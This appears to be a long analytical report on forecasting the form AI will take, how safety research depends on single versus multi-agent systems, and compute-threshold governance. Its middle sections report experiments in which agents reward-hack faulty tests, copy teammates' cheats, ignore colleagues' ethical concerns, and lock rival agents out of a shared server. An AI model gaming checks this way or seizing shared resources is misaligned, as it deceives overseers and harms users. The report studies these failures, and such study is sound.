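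Price is part of the appeal. At the developers' advertised rates, one long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about seventy attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help with a step the model manages occasionally, but not with one it can never do. An attacker with thousands of possible victims can also skip the difficult ones, so using a model a few months behind the frontier matters less than it would against a single well-defended target.

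People resell access to closed models, so providers do not fully control who uses those models, either. Providers can still cut off an account when they discover how the customer is using it, and the customer then has to find another, whereas an attacker with downloaded weights does not need an account.

| Dimension | Best current measure | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | Open-weight models about four months behind closed ones on general tests, and six to seven in cyber capabilities | Roughly steady, but unknown for unreleased models |
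| Service provision | Five US companies own 71% of AI compute | Concentrating, from 63% in early 2024 |
| Control: choosing tasks | About a billion users of OpenAI's models alone | Widely spread, with no good series over time |
| Control: changing or withdrawing models | Providers can do this to closed models, but nobody can recall published weights | Depends on which models developers choose to publish |

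## What current AI forecasts say about form

AI surveys, tournaments and mathematical models largely predict when AI will reach some level of ability, without addressing what form it will take. Scenario studies do address form, and several sort futures by who controls AI, but they seldom estimate how likely those futures are. As a result, a reader can find dozens of probabilities for dates and very few for form.

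### What surveys, tournaments and models ask

The research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers when machines will outperform people at every task. The median answer was 2060 in its 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. The median for the automation of all jobs moved from 2164 to 2116. Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran the 2023 survey, also asked their 2,778 respondents when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks.

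None of these dates depends on what form AI takes. "Machines outperform people at every task" would be true whether one system did everything or ten thousand firms each built a specialised one. The survey touched on who holds AI in its list of eleven worrying scenarios, which included authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people. But respondents rated how much concern each scenario deserved, not how likely it was.

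The best-known question about AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, assumes a particular form. The question is when a single unified system will arrive, and a collection of subsystems that each handle one of the required tests doesn't qualify. A network of specialised services like Drexler's could therefore do the same work without meeting the question's criteria. The median forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. That date and the survey's 2047 refer to different events, partly because the Metaculus tests are less demanding and partly because only a unified system qualifies.

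In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) estimated the risk of catastrophe and extinction from AI and other causes. The two groups still disagreed about AI after months of discussion. The institute now also runs a panel that repeatedly collects forecasts from the same people.

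In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, panel member Todd (2026) compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened. The forecasts covered scores on mathematics and coding tests, the length of tasks that AI can complete, the share of work done with AI's help, company revenue, GDP and jobs, and the solution of a famous mathematical problem. All of them concerned how capable or widely used AI would be by a certain date. For instance, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

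Revenue forecasts come closest to forecasting form, because Barnett suggested shares of revenue as a measure of how concentrated AI development is. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. But their share depends on the industry's total revenue, and $100 billion could be most of that total or a third of it.

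Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed this field for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and found three main disagreements. People differ on whether larger versions of current methods will be enough for AGI, on how fast AI will change the economy, and on how fast it will improve after reaching human level. The review's term for the economic question is "diffusion", which here refers to the speed of change, not the number of organisations that hold a capability. The review also gives eight definitions of AGI and five groups of indicators to watch. None of these definitions or indicator groups is based on how many AI systems there are, where they run or who owns them.

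The mathematical models in the review have the same gap. *Biological Anchors* (2020) estimates when researchers will be able to afford the computation a brain-like system might need. The *Direct Approach* estimates a date from how a model's errors fall as its training compute grows. A third method uses the record of past attempts at ambitious technologies. Tom Davidson's takeoff model estimates the time between AI that slightly speeds up research and AI that does all of it. GATE adds effects on the economy. Only a 2008 roadmap for simulating a human brain, with an even chance of success by 2064, specifies an unusual kind of machine. None estimates how many developers or owners there will be.

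| Exercise | Date | Degree | Form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 39 tasks, all tasks and all jobs | How good or bad the results will be | Level of concern about a few scenarios |
| Forecasting Research Institute tournament, 2022 | Risk by 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Catastrophe or extinction | Not in the main questions |
| Panel forecasts that Todd scored | Mostly the end of 2025 or 2026 | Test scores, task length, adoption, revenue | Two companies' revenue, without a total |
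| Metaculus AGI question | Year of arrival | A fixed set of tests | One unified system, by definition |
| Models in the RAND review | Year of arrival or length of takeoff | Automation and growth | A simulated brain, in one case |

Sarma and colleagues describe their work as a broad synthesis rather than a systematic review, so they may have missed a model that does forecast form. They do mention "centralization of ownership" once, as a way to compare futures "once timelines are assumed". Considering form only after assuming a date is a mistake if the two depend on each other.

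The review also treats spending as an implicit forecast. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were putting more than $300 billion a year into AI infrastructure, which suggests that they expect very capable AI soon. This spending is at least as clearly a bet on what form AI will take. A company that expected most AI to run on phones would have less reason to build gigawatt data centres, whenever it expected AGI. The review notes, though, that a company may also spend because it is afraid of falling behind, in which case its budget is weaker evidence of what it expects.

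### Scenarios sorted by who holds AI

*AI and Geopolitics*, a RAND paper by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), addresses organisational form by describing four futures that differ in who controls AI development. In the first, American companies stay in charge with little regulation. In the second, the US government takes over. In the third, Chinese organisations announce a surprise breakthrough, and in the fourth, governments, companies and universities form an international consortium. The situation in 2026 is closest to the first, although the US order that led Anthropic to disable two models was a step towards government control.

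The same paper contains claims about form that are easier to score. It predicted that the ability to build powerful AI applications would spread, and this has happened. It also described data and computing power as widely available to large and small companies. That was a poor description of the inputs to a frontier model, since five companies now own 71% of the world's AI compute. The forecast "AI will spread" is too vague to cover both claims because it doesn't distinguish the ability to build applications from access to data and computing power.

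In July 2025 RAND published eight more futures, arranged by how centralised AGI development is and how the balance of power changes. geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises three of them. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the United States pulls ahead. In "The Corked Bottle", a large malfunction leads the world to stop. RAND chose futures with very large effects, which it called "perhaps unlikely but significant", so the number of centralised futures among the eight doesn't indicate how likely centralisation is.

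The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* combines the pace of progress (fast or gradual) with how concentrated development is (dominated by one actor or spread among competitors) to produce five scenarios, each with two endings. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) consulted experts for *Advanced AI* and used morphological analysis, a method in which researchers list the possible values of several factors and look for combinations that fit together.

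The "Plateau" scenario is the closest parallel in this literature to the personal computer. Progress slows in 2026 because developers run out of good data, investors lose interest in enormous training runs, and companies compress existing models until they run on phones and laptops. In one ending, people get cheap, useful AI and have time to adapt to it. In the other, an American company publishes an open-weight model four months after a rival's breakthrough. A research collective removes its safeguards, criminals use it for automated hacking, and governments ban the publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In the "Big AI" scenario, by contrast, a series of deepfake crises leads the United States to restrict open models, and a few companies end up with control.

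"Plateau", which nobody offered as a prediction, claims that small local models flourish because frontier progress has stalled. By late 2026 frontier progress was speeding up, and models that fit on a gaming graphics card were only about a year behind. So local AI could improve without a slowdown at the frontier, though it had not displaced the data centres.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, thought that discussions of AI's future dwelt too much on AGI, short timelines and centralised control. Its two scenarios, by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, describe other forms. In one, people get most of AI's benefits from "Tool AI", capable systems that assist them and have little ability to act alone. In the other, called "d/acc" (decentralized, democratic and defensive acceleration), many groups build technology and prioritise protection.

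The institute also posted questions on Metaculus about milestones in both futures, so forecasters can evidently make forecasts about form when asked. It offered $5,000 for the eight best commenters, judged on the quality of their comments. The prize should encourage interesting arguments, but it does not reward accurate forecasts.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI exists or is about to, rather than forecasting when it will arrive. It considers four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, only one has it, or both have it. The number of holders is central, but the report counts only states, so a country with one secret national project would be in the same phase as a country with twenty competing companies. CNAS advises the US government to prepare to steal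 or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. That preparation is useful only if China would remain the only holder for longer than the copying would take, which still needs to be forecast.

Defenders of scenarios usually argue that planners don't need probabilities, because they can test each policy against every future and keep the ones that work in most of them. This is sensible when precautions are easy to take, but planners have to judge which future is more likely when precautions are burdensome and conflict with each other. For example, restricting open weights conflicts with preventing a monopoly.

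### Three forecasts that can be scored

A few writers have forecast both when AI will arrive and what form it will take. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) is a year-by-year forecast in which developers gain less from making models larger and more from running them longer, in teams of cooperating copies that he called bureaucracies. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted ever larger computing clusters, growing secrecy and eventually a government project. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo and four colleagues, follows a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent.

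| Forecast | Claim about form | Due | Result by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | Longer running and teams of copies matter more than size | 2026 | Mostly right |
| *Situational Awareness* | The largest cluster draws about a gigawatt | 2026 | Right: about 1,037 megawatts at New Carlisle |
| *Situational Awareness* | Secrecy makes it much harder for open models to compete | Following years | Wrong so far: an average lag of about four months |
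| *Situational Awareness* | Leading laboratories' methods and progress diverge | Following years | No sign of it in progress: top scores of 169, 169 and 166 |
| *Situational Awareness* | The US government runs an AGI project | 2027 or 2028 | Not due |
| *AI 2027* | The leader has the equivalent of 2.5 million H100 chips | Late 2025 | Too high: about 1.7 million for OpenAI |
| *AI 2027* | Other American companies are three to nine months behind the leader | From 2025 | Wrong for released models, unknown for internal ones |
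| *AI 2027* | China merges its leading AI work around one company | From mid-2026 | Wrong so far: several companies still release rival models |
| *AI 2027* | The leader keeps its best model for internal use | Early 2027 | Not due, though two companies already hold stronger models than they sell |

The claims about physical form did better than those about organisations. Aschenbrenner forecast gigawatt clusters by extending the trend in cluster size, much as Gordon Bell had forecast the price of a computer. He had no comparable trend for predicting whether rivals would keep up with one another or whether Beijing would merge its companies. His claim about open models failed even though its premise was largely correct. Leading laboratories did stop publishing their methods, but followers found other ways to catch up.

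These nine claims come from three famous documents, and another reader might pick different claims or mark them less strictly. The single leader in *AI 2027* is especially hard to mark. *AI 2027* uses an invented company, OpenBrain, to avoid naming a real one, and a story with one leader is easier to follow than one with three, so the gap between OpenBrain and its rivals may not be meant as a strong claim.

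Still, *AI 2027* has been much more accurate about pace than about form. Todd estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts. It even underestimated revenue, forecasting that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But its accuracy about the speed of progress did not extend to its forecasts about China's industry.

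### A country in a data centre, or an assistant for everyone

The heads of two AI companies have made what look like rival forecasts of the form AI will take. In an October 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Millions of copies of one model would think at 10 to 100 times human speed, and each could work alone or with the others. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta promised "personal superintelligence", an AI that knows its owner well, helps with the owner's goals, and is often used through devices such as glasses. He contrasted this with unnamed companies that want to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work.

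The two pictures are more compatible than they sound. Amodei's phrase describes where the AI runs and how many copies there are, but doesn't specify who would govern them. Zuckerberg's is about who sets the tasks, and leaves open where the computing happens. Millions of copies in a Meta data centre could each serve one person through a pair of glasses. In Barnett's terms, development and service provision would then be concentrated while users chose the tasks, which is roughly how chatbots already work. Meta's hosted-only Muse Spark fits this arrangement.

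The important disagreement would be over what happens when the owner of the glasses and the owner of the data centre want different things, which neither slogan covers. An AI that Meta can change or withdraw is personal in a weaker sense than one that runs on a computer its user owns.

These statements are somewhat less reliable as forecasts because Anthropic sells AI to businesses and Meta wants to sell devices to consumers. But they are also plans from people with the money to carry them out. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts can influence what they predict. They give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation and became a schedule that chip companies felt they had to meet. A company's forecast is therefore good evidence of what it will try to build, but much weaker evidence that customers, competitors and governments will go along.

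### Forecasting date and form together

Form may depend on when AI arrives. If AGI comes soon, it will probably come from current methods and require a training run that few can afford. If it takes decades, hardware will be cheaper and more people will know how to build it. Suppose a forecaster thinks that development will be concentrated with 70% probability if AGI arrives early and 30% if it arrives late. The overall probability of concentration is

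P(concentrated) = 0.7 × P(early) + 0.3 × P(late)

With a 40% chance of early arrival, the probability of concentration is (0.4 × 0.7) + (0.6 × 0.3), or 46%. If the forecaster then sees faster progress than expected and raises the chance of early arrival to 80%, the probability of concentration rises to (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.3), or 62%. It rises even though the forecaster has no new evidence about companies, chips or open weights.

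| Outcome | 40% chance of early arrival | 80% chance of early arrival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early and concentrated | 28% | 56% |
| Early and spread out | 12% | 24% |
| Late and concentrated | 18% | 6% |
| Late and spread out | 42% | 14% |

Separate forecasts of date and form would miss this. Someone who knew only that early arrival had a 40% chance and concentration a 46% chance might multiply them and get an 18% chance of both, when the correct figure is 28%. That underestimate matters because an early, concentrated future leaves governments and competitors the least time to respond.

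Evidence about form is also evidence about the date of arrival. If the forecaster starts at 40% for early arrival and then learns that development will be concentrated, the chance of early arrival rises to 28/46, or about 61%.

The 70% and 30% are made up, and it is open to dispute which should be higher. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that a lead compounds might expect extra years to help the leader. If the probability of concentration is 30% given early arrival and 70% given late, the same change in dates lowers it from 54% to 38%. Only a forecaster who thinks the two probabilities are equal can revise the date without also revising the forecast of form. Metaculus users have moved their median date almost four decades earlier since 2020, so anyone who formed a view of concentration then should at least check whether it relied on the old date.

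A conditional forecast like this does not show that early arrival causes concentration. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives an example from elections. The economy might tend to be bad after one party wins only because a bad economy helped it win. Similarly, huge spending by a few companies could both bring AGI forward and keep its development in their hands. If a government slowed AI down without affecting that spending, AGI might arrive later with its development just as concentrated.

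Prediction markets seldom ask conditional questions, partly because they have to refund everyone's money if the condition never comes true. Alexander hopes AI forecasters will answer these questions instead, since they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and asking them about a thousand combinations of circumstances costs little. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions. They also underestimate AI, as human superforecasters do. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI announced a solution to one in September. If a joint forecast of date and form puts the date too late, its probabilities for form will also be wrong.

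### Questions that could be settled

To make forecasts more useful for decisions, Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions and tournaments about the next 6 to 24 months. The same approach could work for forecasting AI's form, with one question for each of Barnett's dimensions and a slightly longer horizon.

| Dimension | Question | What would settle it | Starting point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
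| Development | By the end of 2028, how many organisations will have released a model that scores at least as high as the best one released by 30 June 2028? | The Epoch Capabilities Index on 31 January 2029 | At least three, for the equivalent six months to October 2026 |
| Service provision | Will the five largest owners of AI chips hold more than 80% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2028? | Epoch AI's central estimate | 71% at the end of 2025 |
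| Control | In 2027 or 2028, will a government order lead a developer to withdraw one of the ten highest-scoring models from customers in more than one country? | The published order or the developer's statement | It happened in June 2026 |

The question about development counts organisations within six months of the frontier, rather than within a certain number of points, because a point represents fewer months when progress speeds up. The 80% threshold is close to the recent trend, so both answers are plausible. The top five owners' share rose by about four percentage points a year between early 2024 and the end of 2025, and at that rate it would reach roughly 83% by the end of 2028.

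Each question measures something slightly different from what people want to know. A laboratory could be a year ahead with a model it never releases without changing the count of organisations. The chip ownership question counts companies that rent out chips instead of those that use them to provide services. The control question has the most serious problem, because it measures whether governments use their power to withdraw models, not whether they have it. If no government withdraws a model in two years, users may be safely in control, or governments may have had no reason to interfere. Barnett's example of Amazon's rented servers has the same ambiguity.

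The measurements needed to resolve a forecast may also be missing, or may change before the deadline. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined the public evidence on a selection of 62 AI systems. None of the 35 open-weight systems had a METR estimate of the length of task it could complete, so the public record would not have settled even a precisely worded question about how far open models trail closed ones in task length. Training compute was unknown for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026. METR also revised its test. Among seven systems measured on both versions, a doubling on the old scale corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one, so a threshold written for the old version would have meant something different by the deadline.

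Questions about dates share many of these difficulties. "AGI" is hard to define, long-running questions tie up forecasters' money, and tests go out of date, yet Metaculus has had an AGI question for years. The difficulty peculiar to form is that the question writer has to know the options. In 1966 somebody could have asked what share of American computing the utilities would sell in 1976, and looked up the answer later. A forecaster who answered "very little" would have correctly predicted that the utilities would fail, but the question would have given nobody a reason to think about home computers.

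## What safety research assumes about the number and kind of AI systems

Safety research also depends on forecasts of what form AI will take, although researchers seldom state them. The usual way to make an AI safe is to train one model to behave well, test it, fix any problems and then release it. This works if the danger lies in the model itself, if somebody can find the developer responsible for fixing it, and if a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a group.

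Tomašev and colleagues point out that most current safety methods were designed for a single powerful AI. If the first AGI is one system built by one institution, that institution can measure its abilities, study its aims and add safeguards before anyone depends on it, but there is no such opportunity with a network of agents that has many owners.

Even for a single agent, it can be hard to tell which developer is responsible. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, which covers 30 agents on the market at the end of 2025, most combine one company's model with software that another company built around it, so no single organisation is clearly responsible for the result. For 25 of the 30, the developers published no results from their own safety tests, and 23 had no published results from outside testers.

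A group of AI systems may also be able to do things that its members cannot do alone, in which case the danger comes from the group rather than any one model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents shared a forum while they searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266, while agents working independently found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text and found roughly half its flaws in places where the independent agents had not been told to look. Elsewhere, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the group had a new ability, though the two methods had only 12 flaws in common.

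### Cheating that spreads

Researchers have tested the assumption about groups more thoroughly. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, recording the design and predictions of each in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An honest agent could report the fault or submit a correct program that failed the test. Making the program return the wrong answer that the test expected was *reward hacking*, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

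Most of the agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of each member's last submission and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. The table gives the share of agents that cheated.

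| Model | No cheats in the record | One | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

In tests that used only a clean record, gpt-4.1 would appear to be the most honest of these models. But after one accepted cheat, it cheated far more often than gpt-5.6-terra.

However, agents also cheated when working alone. The team instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, the agent repeated it in 72 of 84 cases, compared with 84 of 84 when it appeared as a teammate's. A test of one agent could therefore have revealed most of this weakness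 by showing it an accepted cheat. The results are stronger evidence against testing models in unrealistically clean surroundings than against testing them one at a time.

Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the record gave no verdict on the earlier cheat, and 82% if it marked the cheat as accepted.

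It is less clear how long the habit lasts. In one experiment, agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Of the fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Cheating spread to 30% of agents within a few rounds if the honest agents stayed silent and to 12% if they posted warnings. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

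Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The percentages therefore don't indicate how often cheating would spread through a real company's agents.

### Problems that nobody owns

Teams can also do harm when no agent breaks a rule. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams using the same model on ten consulting jobs and two software jobs. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics. Some consulting agents raised ethical concerns, but their teammates ignored them and then stopped emailing them.

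Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it would have to treat at least 27 people, at an average cost of

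(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all using the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing Mythos Preview teams on the news task would not have warned an operator about the gap on the sepsis task.

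Srinivasan and colleagues had an AI read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams were less likely to do these things, because agents tended to stick to their assigned parts. Psychologists call it *diffusion of responsibility* when each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The transcripts therefore suggest that the teams' lower safety scores did not simply reflect a choice to accept more missed cases in return for lower costs.

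Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, averaged over the models. Adjusting statistically for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. The adjustment relies on correlations, but it fits what happened when the researchers changed the teams. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, often helped. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with written safety requirements from the manager. Group chats and peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

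Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap on the news task, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of it with only one model. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models, and Shen and colleagues had found no consistent gap with OpenAI's models.

### A separate agent for each person

The agents in those teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studies agents whose users want different things. Across 77 scenarios, it compares a single coordinator acting for all users with teams in which each user has a separate agent.

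In some scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents achieved 30% when they could send messages and 7% when they could not. Many agents in the larger groups never acted. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

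In another setting, agents placed a group order or booking, and one user had a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. The agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the request, but the message had reached that agent by the time it committed the group in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of reruns with the rule and 46% of those without it.

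These experiments mainly test coordination, which is only part of safety, and the results depended heavily on instructions. At a simulated clinic, separate Opus 5 agents got urgent patients seen and displaced patients rebooked in 70.5% of cases. Stricter booking instructions raised this to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. A coordinator also isn't always available, since rival companies may not want to share all their plans with one agent. Rules like the one about checkout are more widely useful because they don't require users to share an agent.

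### Why work on single models still matters

The choice of model made a large difference in groups too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where Vaid showed it a teammate's accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model in the experiments, and Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Anthropic put three copies of a model on a shared server and told each to translate the same program into a different language. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though Mythos models often locked out their rivals first. None of the agents had a harmful goal, and each was following its user's instructions.

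Shen and colleagues tested whether a better-trained model closes the gap between single agents and teams. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 reduced the ethics gap on consulting jobs from 0.48 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap fell from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task but stayed at 0.14 on the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues later found large sepsis gaps with newer models in teams that were organised differently. Better training of single models can therefore help a group, but not reliably.

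Apart from Chinese products, almost all the agents in the AI Agent Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini. So a developer that corrects a fault in one of these models can improve many products at once, including those from companies that do no safety research.

The same concentration also spreads flaws, as Hubinger's argument about similar systems would suggest. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a software project the same name. That was harmless, but copies can also make the same bad decision at the same time. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found that small differences between agents can help. Groups of nine agents using a model called Sol completed an average of 6.00 out of eight jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent's instructions contained a different number, but fell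 to 5.12 when all nine got the same number.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson recommends monitoring a model with a different model, ideally one from a different family, because copies tend to fail together. Anderson also found almost no tests of groups of models in system cards, the reports developers publish about new models.

### Safety work in three worlds

The value of each kind of safety work depends on who has the models. In the first of the three worlds below, one developer keeps a dominant system for internal use. In the second, a few companies host models for everybody else. In the third, many people run open-weight models they have modified. *Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a model.

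| Safety work | One internal system | A few hosted models | Many modified open models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment training | Essential, since no comparable system could resist a failure | High value, because one correction reaches many users | A useful default that owners can remove |
| Testing before release | Useful only if it happens before internal use | High value if it covers groups and tools | Shows some of what people could do with the model, but not how modified copies will behave |
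| Interpretability | High value, but only insiders can do it | High value, with limited outside access | Any researcher can do it, but owners can ignore the results |
| Monitoring by the provider | Can cover everything, but the developer is watching itself | High value within each company | Little value, because many users have no provider |
| Rules for interaction between agents | The developer can impose them on all copies | Companies must agree on them, or shared services must impose them | Badly needed and hard to enforce |

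Research on groups of agents would still matter if there were only one AI system and its developer used it only internally. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng, Najt and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents, all running an early version of one model, that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Cheating could spread through such a team, and it could become unclear who is responsible for what. But the team's owner could appoint a safety lead, control what the agents see and stop them all, which no one could do if the agents belonged to thousands of strangers. The greater danger in this scenario is that the developer never releases the system, so a test tied to release never takes place.

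Testing a hosted model is not quite the same as testing the product. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The provider can therefore change the safeguards without training a new model. But it cannot set rules for a rival's agents, so a shop or booking service where the two companies' agents meet may have to set them.

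If AI takes the form of modified open models, alignment training and testing lose much of their value, but interpretability becomes easier for outsiders. Vaid could examine the internals of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, while the model looked at an accepted cheat. On a scale from 0, its state when working alone, to 1, its state when told that cheating was allowed, the model scored 0.49. Vaid had access to the OpenAI and Anthropic models only through their providers' interfaces and reported no such measurement for them.

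Some researchers see having many agents as an advantage. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, argue that limited resources and many interacting agents could help make AI safe. Tomašev and colleagues think a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can watch transactions between agents more easily than the reasoning inside one. They propose markets in which every agent has an identity linked to a legal owner, pays a deposit that it loses if it causes harm, and has to stop when activity becomes abnormal.

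The plan from Tomašev and colleagues would work best where agents have to use the market to get something they need. The owner of an open model could keep it out of the market, and safety checks could make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge the cost problem and suggest that certified agents could charge higher prices. They also require each agent to be aligned before it enters the market, so their plan supplements work on single models.

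Testing groups of agents would be useful in all three worlds, but it is expensive. Running a team of Opus 5 agents through 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* once took about 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Paliskara and colleagues say most researchers cannot yet afford such experiments. Developers with their own models and data centres can afford them, but in a world of modified open models they would not know which combinations of agents to test.

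## How a wrong forecast of form would change governance plans

Governments have to choose rules for AI before they know what form it will take. Some plans work only if a few developers make all the dangerous models, while others are designed for a world in which almost anyone can run one. Even plans of the first kind depend on different facts. Compute thresholds work only if training runs are few and expensive, chip controls only if AI runs on hardware that officials can track, and threats to attack data centres only if the data centres are easy to find.

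### Compute and revenue thresholds

A *compute threshold* is an amount of computing power above which a training run or a machine triggers a legal duty. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. It presumes that a model trained with more than that poses a "systemic risk", so the developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

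California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act will use the same revenue threshold from January 2027. Both states require large developers to publish safety frameworks. The deadline for reporting a critical incident is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

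These laws assume that a dangerous model requires a very expensive training run. The revenue test spares universities and start-ups the paperwork, but it also assumes that whoever pays for such a run earns a lot of money. A secret state laboratory has no revenue, and a company that gives its model's weights away may earn little from them.

The EU's threshold dates from 2023 and is becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April for the regulatory news service MLex that tens of models would soon exceed it, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments wanted one. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began. If 30 models exceeded the threshold, the unit would have about one person for each.

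Better algorithms also let developers build more capable models while staying below the compute threshold. If the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, a developer in late 2026 needs only about 5 × 10²³ operations to match a model that took 10²⁵ in late 2023. The threshold therefore covers more and more models that are far from the frontier, and misses some that would have been at the frontier when officials set it.

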